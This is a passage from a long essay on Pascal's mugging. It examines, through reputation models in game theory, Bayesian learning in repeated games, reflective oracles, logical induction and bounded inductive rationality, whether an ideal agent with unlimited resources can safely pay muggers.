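The agent with unlimited resources is not obviously worse off. It accepts the honest offer every day and gets every cure, while an agent that accepts one offer in ten misses nine cures out of ten. Everyone else is worse off, because more and more people give up useful work to make up cures that don't exist.

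If the prize is only money, this agent is indifferent to every offer, as it was to Vishal's. If it happened to accept 10 per cent of them, fraudsters would break even with either 999 fakes or 5,000, since the number of fakes does not depend on the agent's credence. With 5,000 fakes, the agent would lose about 4 dollars on each accepted offer and would not care. A balanced walk could occur only by coincidence.

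SebastianG might reply that the two claims describe different stages, with the agent first paying a few thousand muggers because it can afford to and only later looking for an equilibrium. But if the first payment costs the agent nothing, the ten-thousandth costs nothing either. An agent that objects only to an endless series of payments is like Eve with Satan's apple, who had no reason to refuse any particular piece.

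Suppose the agent has unlimited money but only enough time to hear 1,000 offers a day, chosen at random, and it pays for every offer it hears. Fraudsters then stop arriving when there are 10,000 offers, because a one-in-ten chance of being heard just covers the cost of a fake. Limited time therefore caps the number of fakes, but the agent still loses money. It pays out 5,000 dollars a day and hears the honest offer on one day in ten. Even if we count the cure as worth 5,000 dollars, the agent loses an average of 4,500 dollars a day.

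The agent's gains and losses can balance only if they are counted in time. Suppose hearing an offer takes a minute and the cure is worth 5,000 minutes of the agent's other work. Fakes then multiply until there are 4,999 for each honest offer, and a minute spent listening is worth no more than a minute of other work. SebastianG's fourth claim is then true of the agent's time, but the first claim is false of it because the agent minds losing time.

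A vast but finite fortune seems more promising, since each payment costs its owner a little. Suppose a millionaire breaks even on the cure at a credence of one in 1,000, and that a dollar matters less to people in proportion to their wealth. The millionaire faces 1,000 offers a day, accepts 100 and pays 500 dollars, or 0.05 per cent of the fortune. A billionaire minds each payment a thousandth as much and so breaks even at one in a million. Fraudsters respond by making a thousand times as many fakes, so the billionaire faces a million offers a day, accepts 100,000 and pays 500,000 dollars, again 0.05 per cent of the fortune.

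An equilibrium therefore exists for any finite fortune. Greater wealth reduces the harm from each mugging, but fake offers multiply until the total harm is as great as before. The only exception is an infinite fortune, because no number of fakes would make its owner refuse.

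## An agent known to refuse

In the market of fake offers, the agent judged each offer separately, and the fraudsters adjusted to its decisions. It could instead choose one policy towards all muggers and let them see it. A mugger who expects a refusal has no reason to come, so the agent may gain by turning down deals that look good individually. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1970s, mostly through a story about a chain of shops.

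### Selten's chain of shops

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974) describes a chain with a branch in each of several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war. A price war costs the chain more than sharing would, but it might deter rivals in later towns.

A series of muggings can have the same structure. Suppose 20 muggers approach the agent one after another, and each can see how it treated the earlier ones. When each mugger makes his demand, refusing is worse for the agent than paying, because the mugger might carry out his threat. The commonsense response is to refuse the first few so that the rest stay away.

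Reasoning backwards gives a different answer. When the twentieth mugger comes, there is nobody left to deter, so the agent pays. The nineteenth mugger knows that the twentieth will come regardless, so refusing the nineteenth would achieve nothing, and the agent pays him too. The same argument applies to the eighteenth and so on back to the first. Even if the agent had refused the first ten, the eleventh would still expect it to pay. Selten called this conflict between plausible behaviour and game theory a paradox, and thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality.

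### One chance in a thousand

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept everyone rational but had the challengers assign a small probability p to the defender being "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. A weak defender loses by fighting, but if it ever gives in, everyone knows from then on that it is weak.

Suppose each mugger demands 1 and makes a profit of b if the agent pays, so making the demand costs him 1 − b. He comes only if the chance of a refusal is below b. When one mugger is left, a weak agent pays, so the chance of a refusal is p, and the mugger stays away if p is above b. When two are left, a weak agent refuses the next one just often enough for a refusal to raise the muggers' credence that the agent is not weak from p to b. The chance of a refusal is then p/b, so the next mugger stays away if p is above b². In general, muggers stay away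 while p is above b^n, where n is the number of muggers left.

Suppose b is 0.5 and p is 0.001. Since 0.5^10 is about 0.00098 and 0.5^9 is about 0.00195, muggers stay away until fewer than ten remain. If 1,000 could come, the first 991 stay away and the 992nd comes. A weak agent refuses him about 26 per cent of the time. If it pays, the last eight come as well. Without the one-in-a-thousand suspicion, all 1,000 would come and the agent would pay every one.

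The opportunist who kept his promises for up to twenty rounds relied on the same backward reasoning, but here the agent has a reputation to protect.

Muggings are harder to deter when they are easier to attempt. The table shows how many muggers at the end of the series may try despite the agent's reputation for refusing.

| Cost of a demand, as a share of the price | Chance of a strong agent: 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a strong agent: 1 in 1,000,000 |
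|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 19 |
| 10% | 65 | 131 |
| 1% | 687 | 1,374 |

If a demand costs nothing, b is 1, and muggers keep coming unless they are certain of a refusal.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result for a defender that always loses by fighting, but that challengers suspect may follow a fixed rule of always fighting. In one example, the challengers' alternatives are worth at least three quarters of what they would make if the defender gave in. However many challengers there are, a defender that always fights then faces at most 4 challenges if the initial suspicion is about one in a thousand, 9 if it is one in a million and 14 if it is one in a billion.

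The muggers themselves needn't even suspect that the agent is a natural refuser. Milgrom and Roberts describe a case in which two challengers both know that the defender is not a natural fighter, but the defender does not know whether the later one knows this. The defender would therefore fight the earlier challenger, hoping to mislead the later one. The earlier challenger foresees this and stays away.

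SebastianG's agent can make little use of this. If everyone knows that it is an ideal reasoner, and knows that everyone else knows it too, p is zero and Selten's backward argument applies to any finite series of muggings. If the agent has already paid a few thousand muggers because it could afford to, later muggers in Kreps and Wilson's model will ignore any refusal.

### A patient agent and an endless series

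Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once. The long-lived player's Stackelberg strategy is the one it would most like to commit to. If there is any positive probability that the player always follows this strategy, a patient enough player does almost as well in every equilibrium as if it had committed to it.

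*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof. Suppose the agent refuses everyone. Each time it refuses a mugger who thought refusal less than 50 per cent likely, the muggers' credence that it always refuses at least doubles. If that credence starts at 0.001, it can double at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take it above 1. So at most nine muggers will ever arrive thinking the agent is more likely to pay than to refuse. The agent's losses to those nine matter little if it cares enough about the future.

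This guarantee concerns the agent's total payoff, and the agent's reputation may not last if it can pay in secret. Wolitzky describes a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson about opponents who see only imperfect evidence of what the player did. Once they are convinced that the player follows its policy, one more piece of bad evidence hardly changes their minds, so the player is tempted to depart from the policy now and then. It does so infinitely often, and its reputation eventually disappears. The reputation can last if opponents think the player's character might change from time to time, because the player then has a continuing reason to stick to its policy.

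### Whether wealth favours refusing

Building a reputation for refusing can take a lot of resources. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argued in "Rational Appeasement" (2004) that giving in to some challengers can be right for a defender who lacks the resources to fight them all.

Suppose a shopkeeper has 1,000 dollars, and each racketeer demands 100 dollars and does 400 dollars of damage if the shopkeeper refuses. If the racketeers resemble the challengers in Milgrom and Roberts's example and think there is a one-in-a-million chance that he is stubborn, he may have to refuse nine of them, at a cost of 3,600 dollars, before the rest stay away. He can afford only two refusals, which would leave him with 200 dollars, and every racketeer would then know that he cannot keep refusing. He does better to pay, at least while he looks for help. A shopkeeper with unlimited money could refuse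 all nine and anyone who came later.

On this argument, unlimited resources favour refusing, contrary to SebastianG's conclusion that a rich agent need not bother to prevent muggings. But being able to bear the consequences of refusing is not a reason to refuse.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the benefit of deterring a mugger is the price the agent would otherwise have paid. If refusing leaves the agent worse off than paying by 100 times that price, each refusal has to deter more than 100 later muggers to be worthwhile. An agent that does not mind paying gains nothing from deterring muggers, however many it deters. It is indifferent between paying and refusing if the threatened damage is only financial, because it doesn't mind that loss either, but it should pay every time if the mugger threatens people's lives.

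So money helps the agent to refuse only if it still has a reason to want fewer muggings. One such reason is that muggings can hurt people even when the agent pays. Suppose an agent with unlimited money cares only about saving lives. It pays every ransom, which attracts 100 kidnappers a year, and one hostage in 100 still dies by accident, so one person dies each year. If the agent were known never to pay, one hostage in five would die, but perhaps only two kidnappers a year would be ignorant enough to try, for an average of 0.4 deaths a year. Refusing saves lives as long as fewer than five kidnappers a year still come.

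The agent will find this policy hard to keep, because each time a kidnapper comes, refusing raises the hostage's risk of death from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, while paying costs only money the agent will never miss. It is like Kreps and Wilson's weak defender, which fights only because of what later challengers would conclude if it gave in. It could also bind itself in advance, as Eve needed to do with Satan's apple.

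### Threats and promises

Refusal works differently against threats and promises. A threat leaves the agent worse off than if the mugger had never come, so the agent loses nothing if everyone who might threaten it stays away. But an honest promise leaves it better off, so an agent that refuses all promises gets rid of the fraudsters but also turns away the stranger who would have given it 5,000 dollars for 5.

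To tell which kind an offer is, it helps to ask what would happen if the person making it had no hope of payment. The wording doesn't settle it, because a racketeer may promise to protect a shop and a surgeon may warn that a patient will die without an expensive operation. With no hope of payment, the racketeer would have no reason to break the shop's window, so a policy of refusing protects the shop. The patient would still be ill, so a policy of refusing surgeons wouldn't prevent the harm.

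By this test, Yudkowsky's mugger is making a threat and Bostrom's is making a promise. If Yudkowsky's mugger, who claims powers from outside the Matrix, is threatening people only to get five dollars, an agent that never pays gives him no reason to threaten them. But if Bostrom's mugger is honest, Pascal loses 1,000 quadrillion happy days by refusing, without preventing any harm.

Levine and Fudenberg's theorem also needs changing in games where players move one after another, because different strategies can then produce the same observed behavior. If nobody approaches the agent, nobody learns how it would have responded. This is harmless when the agent wants to keep muggers away, but it is a problem when the agent wants honest strangers to know that it would accept their offers, because they may never approach it to find out.

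### Accepting just rarely enough

The agent can also accept some promises and refuse the rest. In the market where each fake cost 50 cents and brought in 5 dollars if it succeeded, the agent accepted 10 per cent of offers and gained nothing. Suppose it can publicly fix its rate at 9 per cent instead. A fake now brings in 45 cents on average, less than it costs, so the fraudsters leave. The honest stranger keeps coming, and the agent accepts on 9 days in 100, gaining an average of about 450 dollars a day.

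The agent can extend this to other prices by keeping a mugger's average takings at 45 cents. It accepts a demand for 5 dollars 9 per cent of the time, and one for 500 dollars 0.09 per cent of the time. These probabilities do not depend on the promised prize, so a fraudster gains nothing by promising a larger one.

Abandoning this policy is tempting because, once the fakes are gone, the agent knows that every offer is honest but still has to turn down 4,995 dollars on 91 days out of 100. If it starts accepting more often, the fakes come back.

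Wolitzky notes that the reputation theorem extends to policies that involve chance, since each response is evidence about the underlying rate. But at one offer a day, it would take about ten years to distinguish a rate of 9 per cent from one of 10 per cent with reasonable confidence. A rate of 5 per cent could be distinguished from 10 per cent within about five months, although the agent would then gain only about 250 dollars a day. The agent may do best to start well below the limit and move closer as its record grows.

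An agent that has no use for money and wants only the honest stranger's cure would still rather accept every cure it is offered. It would have a reason to refuse cures only if it also cared about something else, such as the effort fraudsters waste on fakes.

### Being seen to tell the difference

If the agent can often recognise a mugging, it would do better to refuse only the offers that look like one. But other people may see which offers it accepts and refuses without seeing why. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies when a player in this position can build a reputation for responding to the right circumstances.

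One of the paper's examples is about deterrence. An opponent cooperates or attacks, and the long-lived player gets a private signal of the opponent's choice, then accommodates or fights. The long-lived player wants a reputation for fighting only when it detects an attack. But if it has fought half the time, opponents may think it fights at random, in which case they might as well attack. The paper quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step deters them only if they will be safe when they stop.

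Suppose the agent gets 1 for accepting an honest offer, x for refusing one, y for paying a mugger and 0 for refusing him. It then loses 1 − x by refusing an honest offer and y by refusing a mugger. Applied to muggings, Luo and Wolitzky's result is that a patient agent can secure the reputation it wants if x + y is less than 1, so that it loses less by refusing a mugger than by refusing an honest person. If x + y is greater than 1 and opponents think it unlikely that the agent follows a fixed policy, the agent does little better than if everyone tried to mug it.

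| | Cost of refusing an honest offer | Cost of refusing a mugger | What a patient agent can expect per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2, y = 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | at least about 0.95 |
| x = 0.8, y = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 0.62 |

These figures assume that the agent's signal is right 95 per cent of the time. In the second row, onlookers who see the agent refuse half the offers have good reason to suspect that it is turning away honest people and paying muggers, because refusing half the offers that way costs it less.

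A Pascal's mugger threatens something enormous so that the agent stands to lose more by refusing him than by refusing anyone else. The agent can avoid this problem by publishing every offer along with its response. Later muggers can then see what it was responding to, so the standard reputation theorem applies again.

### Muggers whom no policy deters

Some dangers do not depend on the agent's policy. Refusing to pay muggers does not change an asteroid's course, a fanatic may make threats whether or not anyone pays, and some muggers may not have heard of the policy. Here the agent must still compare a small payment with a tiny chance of an enormous loss. It also cannot always tell whether it is in one of these cases. If the threat is large enough, even a small chance that the mugger would have come anyway could make paying look better.

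A mugger can also commit first. He might build a machine that carries out the threat unless the agent pays, and leave himself no way to stop it. An agent that has not yet fixed its policy then has good reason to pay. But if the agent had already committed to refusing and the mugger knew this, he would spend money on the machine and gain nothing. Each side therefore wants to commit first and wants the other to know it.

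When both sides have lasting reputations, Kreps and Wilson find that the result resembles a game of chicken. Each side loses by holding out, but hopes that the other is only pretending to be stubborn and will give in first. The outcome depends on the ratio of what each side gains by winning to what it loses by holding out. In a version of their model where play is continuous, suppose each side has a 1 per cent chance of being truly stubborn. If the ratio is the same for both, neither gives in at once. If one side's ratio is twice the other's, the side with the lower ratio, whether agent or mugger, gives in immediately 90 per cent of the time.

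Unlimited resources could raise or lower the agent's ratio. If the agent loses almost nothing by holding out but still dislikes paying, the ratio is very high and the mugger soon gives up. If it does not mind paying, it gains nothing by winning, so the ratio is zero and the mugger only has to wait for it to pay.

There may also be several equilibria. Milgrom and Roberts consider a patient defender facing an endless series of challengers, with no doubt about anyone's motives. In one equilibrium the defender would fight every challenger, so none comes, and in another it never fights, so they all come. Infinitely many others exist, including some in which it gives in to every hundredth challenger and would fight the rest. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem rules out the equilibria that are bad for the agent if muggers have a small suspicion that it always refuses, each mugger comes only once, and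 the agent is patient enough.

The theorem does not carry over to two equally patient players. In an example by Wolitzky, each player gets 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise, so their interests do not conflict. Each also has some chance of being committed to B. Yet if those chances are small and the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which both get almost nothing.

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing what the players are unsure about, and they thought game theory offered no help with that choice. Wolitzky makes a similar point about the chain store, where a small chance that the defender always gives in changes nothing. The agent is protected only if muggers suspect it of being stubborn, and SebastianG's description of an ideal reasoner with unlimited resources gives them no reason to suspect that.

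## Ideal reasoners who predict each other

In the equilibria described so far, everyone already knew how the others would behave. The fraudsters knew that the agent accepted one offer in ten, and the agent knew how many offers were fake. SebastianG assumes that an ideal reasoner could work out how muggers would adapt to it, that they would foresee its response, and that they would all reach an equilibrium. Economists and computer scientists have studied whether players who don't know each other's plans at the start do reach one. Some do, but only under conditions that exclude the enormous prizes of Pascal's mugging.

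The game of Matching Pennies shows the difficulty. Each day, a mugger hides two dollars in one hand, and the agent pays a dollar to pick a hand. If it picks the right one, it keeps the two dollars, so it ends the day a dollar up or a dollar down. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose a hand at random every day, and the agent's winnings follow the kind of random walk that SebastianG describes.

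### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the best-known argument that players will learn to play an equilibrium. In its model, the same players repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees the others' past moves, and starts with a prior, a set of credences about the others' strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move after any possible history. Each player updates its credences by Bayes' rule and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff, giving later payoffs less weight.

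Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others are really using, the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium (the kind used throughout). Game theorists call this weight a "grain of truth", and it can be very small. For example, if the agent starts out 99.9 per cent sure that the mugger picks a hand by tossing a coin, and gives a 0.1 per cent chance that he always uses the left, it considers the two about equally likely after ten lefts in a row. After twenty, it is 99.9 per cent sure that he always uses the left.

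*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoners' dilemma. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever weights a player gives to these strategies, its best reply also has this form, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may be a strategy that neither has considered.

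### Best replies that nobody expected

No method can learn to predict every opponent, so an agent cannot make itself safe by considering every possible strategy and has to leave some out. Nachbar (1996, a working version of a 1997 paper) explains why. Whatever method the agent uses to predict the mugger's next move, the mugger could use the left hand whenever the method gives "left" a probability of one half or less, and the right hand otherwise. The method's probabilities would then be wrong by at least one half every day.

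Suppose, as in Nachbar's example, that the agent and the mugger consider only three strategies: always left, always right, and a coin toss each day. Each gives some weight to all three, so each could learn to predict any of them. But none of the three is a best reply to these beliefs, because none uses what the player learns. The agent would do better to guess once, see where the money was, and pick that hand every day afterward, while the mugger would do better to see which hand the agent picks first and then always hide the money in the other.

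| Agent's first pick | Money's first place | Agent's later picks | Money's later place | Agent's result from day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | Right | Loses every day |
| Left | Right | Right | Right | Wins every day |
| Right | Left | Left | Left | Wins every day |
| Right | Right | Right | Left | Loses every day |

In the first row, the agent sees the money on the left and then on the right, which rules out both "always left" and "always right". It concludes that the mugger is tossing a coin. Neither hand is then better, so it has no reason to change, and it attributes a thousand losses in a row to bad luck. Its calculations were correct, but it gave no weight to the strategy the mugger was using.

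Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this problem is widespread. The theorem covers "neutral" sets of strategies, which roughly means sets that treat the two players alike and include simple variations on their own members, such as swapping left and right. In many games, if players' beliefs let them learn to predict every strategy in such a set, their best replies lie outside it. Each player then does something the other was certain would not happen. Adding more complicated strategies to the set doesn't help, because the best replies become more complicated too.

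This is a serious problem for SebastianG's argument, because Nachbar's players have an unlimited ability to optimise. According to Nachbar, caution and perfect calculation do not guarantee that the players will reach an equilibrium, though they may still reach one. In the three-strategy example, tossing a coin every day is a best reply only for a player who gives no weight to "always left" or "always right". Both players can therefore choose it only if their beliefs are already in equilibrium when the game starts.

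Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a larger class of games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that players need to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. They can do this in an important class of games, including coordination games, where players gain by matching each other. An honest shopkeeper and a regular customer play something like a coordination game, but a mugger gains by being unpredictable.

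### An oracle that answers questions about itself

The agent may be able to avoid guessing by running a copy of the mugger's program, as long as the mugger doesn't also run a copy of the agent's. If both do, each copy starts another copy of the other program, and neither computation ever finishes.

Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether a given program, run on a certain input, will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The program being asked about may toss coins and consult the oracle itself. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

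That last permission prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle breaks no rule. When a program runs forever without an output, the oracle can also treat the missing probability as belonging to either output.

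Leike and colleagues used this device to construct a class of strategies that contains every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out. The class also contains best replies to suitable priors over the class itself, so an agent with such a prior can give some weight to opponents as powerful as itself.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) corrected and completed this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They proved that if Bayesian players with these priors know a computable game and repeat it forever, they eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future each end up choosing a hand almost at random.

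Nachbar's theorem does not apply because it assumes that a set containing a random strategy also contains a predictable version of it, one that makes only moves the random strategy might have made. The oracle's class contains a strategy with no such version. On day n, this strategy queries the oracle about what the nth program on a list of all programs will do that day, and does the opposite. Every predictable program is on the list, so each differs from this strategy on at least one day.

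Wyeth and colleagues also discuss an objection by Foster and Young. A player randomises only if both options seem exactly equally good. If we add a tiny random amount to each payoff, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players no longer randomise, and they cannot predict each other while also playing their best replies. Wyeth and colleagues answer that such arbitrary changes take the game outside their class, and that the oracle has enough freedom to make the two values exactly equal. This is a good answer within the model, but it means the balanced walk depends on the oracle to produce the tie.

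All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of one mind. A mugger and his victim have much less reason to share an oracle.

### When the agent does not know the game

The agent may not know what game it is playing, or even that it has an opponent. Leike and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent can then fail to reach an equilibrium even with a grain of truth. Suppose it always picks the left hand and is almost certain that any other choice would send it to hell, where it would receive nothing forever. The mugger similarly fears departing from his own routine of using the right hand twice and then the left hand once. The agent wins only one day in three. It could do better by picking the right hand, but it never tries, so it never learns that there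 is no hell.

A mugger's threat can work the same way, because an agent that always pays never learns whether the threat was empty. In this example the rewards are limited, so the agent must think hell very likely before fear of it controls its behaviour. If the mugger could threaten an arbitrarily large loss, a tiny credence in the threat would be enough.

Leike and colleagues found that players reach an approximate equilibrium in unknown games if they use Thompson sampling. A player using this method picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current credence in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true before picking again. The player therefore tries actions that a Bayesian might never try.

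Thompson sampling also gives some protection against Pascal's mugger. A player whose credence in the mugger's honesty is one in a million acts on that hypothesis about one time in a million, however large the prize. But this protection comes from departing from expected utility maximization, under which the player would pay every time if the prize were large enough.

Even ideal reasoners may disagree about what counts as an equilibrium. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two identical copies can therefore cooperate in a one-shot prisoners' dilemma, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to a different kind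 of equilibrium, in which each responds best to its own beliefs, including those about how its behaviour resembles that of others. To predict where an ideal agent will settle, we therefore also need to know its decision theory.

### Why the rewards must be limited

Leike and colleagues assume that the reward in each round lies between 0 and 1, that later rewards are discounted enough for their total weight to be finite, and that players have finitely many possible actions and observations. The proofs depend on the first assumption, which Pascal's mugger violates.

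One reason is that the agent has to estimate the value of a strategy that goes on forever. Suppose each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. All the rounds after the first 100 then carry about one part in 38,000 of the total weight. If no reward can exceed 1, the agent can ignore those later rounds and still be nearly right. But if the possible prize doubles every round, each round can matter 1.8 times as much as the last, and the agent can't safely ignore later rounds no matter how far ahead it has looked.

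Accurate prediction is also less useful when prizes have no limit. Suppose the agent has learned, to within one part in a billion, the probability that a mugger will deliver. The remaining error hardly matters for a prize worth 1, but it can change the expected value of a prize worth a quadrillion by up to a million. The mugger can raise the prize faster than the agent improves its predictions, just as he could raise it faster than broken promises lowered the agent's credence. De Blanc also proved that the expected utilities the agent is trying to compare may not exist.

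If the agent's utility has upper and lower limits, we can rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and the theorems apply. They also apply to an agent that has infinite money, deals only in money and doesn't mind losing it. But this agent is indifferent to every outcome, so every strategy is a best reply and we can't use the theorems to predict what it will do.

### Muggers cleverer than their victims

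*Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* approaches the problem less formally, by listing what a good prior should do when an offer might be an attack. When there is no adversary, it should give the same results as the universal prior used in Solomonoff induction. It should heavily penalise offers from less intelligent adversaries, with a larger penalty for a larger gap in intelligence, so these adversaries get nothing. But an attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary should look the same as an honest offer, so that adversary can take the agent's money without the agent noticing.

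A reply pointed out that the universal prior already covers adversaries, since it gives some weight to every computable world, including those with muggers. No computer can calculate this prior, but an agent with a "hypercomputer", a machine that can compute things no ordinary computer can, could use it. Another reply added that such an agent would need to know that nothing else in its universe had a hypercomputer of comparable strength.

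This is the grain of truth problem again. The universal prior covers muggers that an ordinary computer could simulate, but an agent that uses this prior is more powerful than any of them, so the prior leaves out muggers as powerful as the agent. The reflective oracle was designed so that a prior could include them.

An even cleverer mugger can do the opposite of whatever the agent predicts. In Matching Pennies, he wins every day if he can foresee which hand the agent will pick. The agent can best protect itself by choosing a hand with a coin toss, which he cannot foresee. The agent then breaks even on average, however intelligent the mugger is, but it gives up any chance to exploit a foolish mugger who always uses his left hand.

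People who can't calculate a universal prior have other protection, because the threat of punishment discourages muggers. One reply observes that society deals harshly with anyone who claims to have a device that will kill a great many people unless he is paid, and fairly harshly even if nobody believes him.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

Since the agent cannot foresee every mugger, it might settle for limiting how much any of them can take from it over time. Two theories of reasoning under limited computation include standards of this kind.

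*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every claim, and a share in a claim is worth a dollar if the claim is true. Traders are efficiently computable strategies for buying and selling these shares. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, a trader exploits the prices if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed limit. The theory requires that no trader can exploit the reasoner's prices.

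A computer can produce prices that satisfy this requirement. The proof gives each trader a budget that limits its losses and then combines all the traders into one firm. If any trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, so it is enough to set prices that the firm cannot exploit.

By this standard, SebastianG is right about a few thousand payments. A mugger who takes 5 dollars 3,000 times and then retires has made a limited profit, so he has not exploited the agent. But the mugger who kept lowering his price to match the suspicious agent's falling credence did exploit it. Although he made money very slowly, his takings had no upper limit, and he never owed more than one prize at a time. To prevent this, the agent's credence would have to fall fast enough to keep its total losses finite.

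### Promises that lose their standing

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard closer to the mugger's situation. An agent repeatedly chooses between options, states how much reward it expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It considers a collection of hypotheses, each recommending an option and promising a reward.

The agent has to meet two requirements. In the long run, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must either raise its estimate or have evidence against the hypothesis. To get this evidence, it follows the hypothesis's recommendation from time to time and keeps a running total of the rewards minus the promised rewards. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this total falls without limit.

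Suppose keeping its money is worth 0.5 to the agent each day, and a mugger always promises 0.9 but delivers nothing. The agent pays him on days 1, 10, 100 and so on. By day 1,000,000, it has paid seven times and lost 3.5 in total. The mugger's record is −6.3, because he fell short by 0.9 each time. The agent will pay him infinitely often, so its total loss grows without limit, but so slowly that its average loss per day approaches zero. This is perhaps the best formal support for SebastianG's view that an ideal agent can be mugged many times without harm.

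Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a given reward, an agent that meets these requirements earns at least that much on average in the long run. Such an agent therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit.

The method also handles a mugger who can predict the agent perfectly. Suppose he offers the agent a prize worth 1 for its money, but will hand over the prize only if he predicts that it will refuse. Keeping the money is worth 0.5. An agent that knew everything about its own program would face a contradiction, because paying would look better if it knew it would refuse, and refusing would look better if it knew it would pay. The inductive agent doesn't need to know in advance what it will do. It finds from experience that paying brings nothing and refusing brings 0.5, so it learns to refuse.

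Like the theorems about equilibrium, this theory needs limited rewards. If a lottery pays a quadrillion units once in every quadrillion tickets on average, its record over trillions of tests would probably look the same as a fraudulent one's, so the agent could not tell by testing which one it was facing.

The theory also leaves open where two such agents will settle, since they can converge to any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. When a shopkeeper spends 4 dollars making something worth 60 to the agent, any price between 4 and 60 leaves both at least as well off as not trading. SebastianG's random walk, in which the agent gains nothing on average, corresponds to a price of 60, but nothing in the theory favours that price over 20. The agent also learns to choose the option with the greatest immediate reward, so it would not refuse one mugger just to discourage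 later ones.

### Can computation replace money?

SebastianG's fifth claim is that mugging matters only to an agent short of both resources and computation. An agent with unlimited computation could sell some of it, or might not need resources at all.

Selling computation would certainly make the agent rich, since it could solve problems for everyone in the world and charge for the answers. But its customers have only a finite amount to pay, so its fortune would be large but finite. In the market of fake offers, a larger fortune attracted more fakes until the total harm was as great as before. The agent would also need time to find customers, and a mugger might reach it first.

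An agent that cared only about things that happen inside its own computer, such as the happiness of simulated people, might need no other resources, and so would not mind losing a wallet. But a mugger could ask it to run his programs instead, or to stop running its own. He could also threaten people in a simulation that the agent does not control, as Yudkowsky's mugger does. The agent could create even more happy people on its own computer, but it could do that whether or not it paid, so their happiness is no reason to ignore the threat.

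Unlimited computation protects the agent from some muggers. The agent can work out the promised prize itself if it is the answer to a mathematical problem that a computer can solve, and it can check any proof included in the mugger's claim. But computation alone can't establish whether a stranger intends to come back tomorrow with 10 million dollars. If everything the agent has seen fits an honest mugger and a fraud equally well, it can't tell them apart by calculating more and has to pay to find out.

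The theorems about equilibrium put no limit on how long the players take to learn to predict each other, so an agent with little money may run out before it benefits from them. The patient agent, which thought that deliveries were rare but independent events, was prepared to pay 5 dollars a million times before it gave up. Suppose it has unlimited computation but only 100 dollars, and no better use for the money. It calculates the value of every offer correctly, but after paying 20 times it has no money left, and its credence is still almost exactly one in a million.
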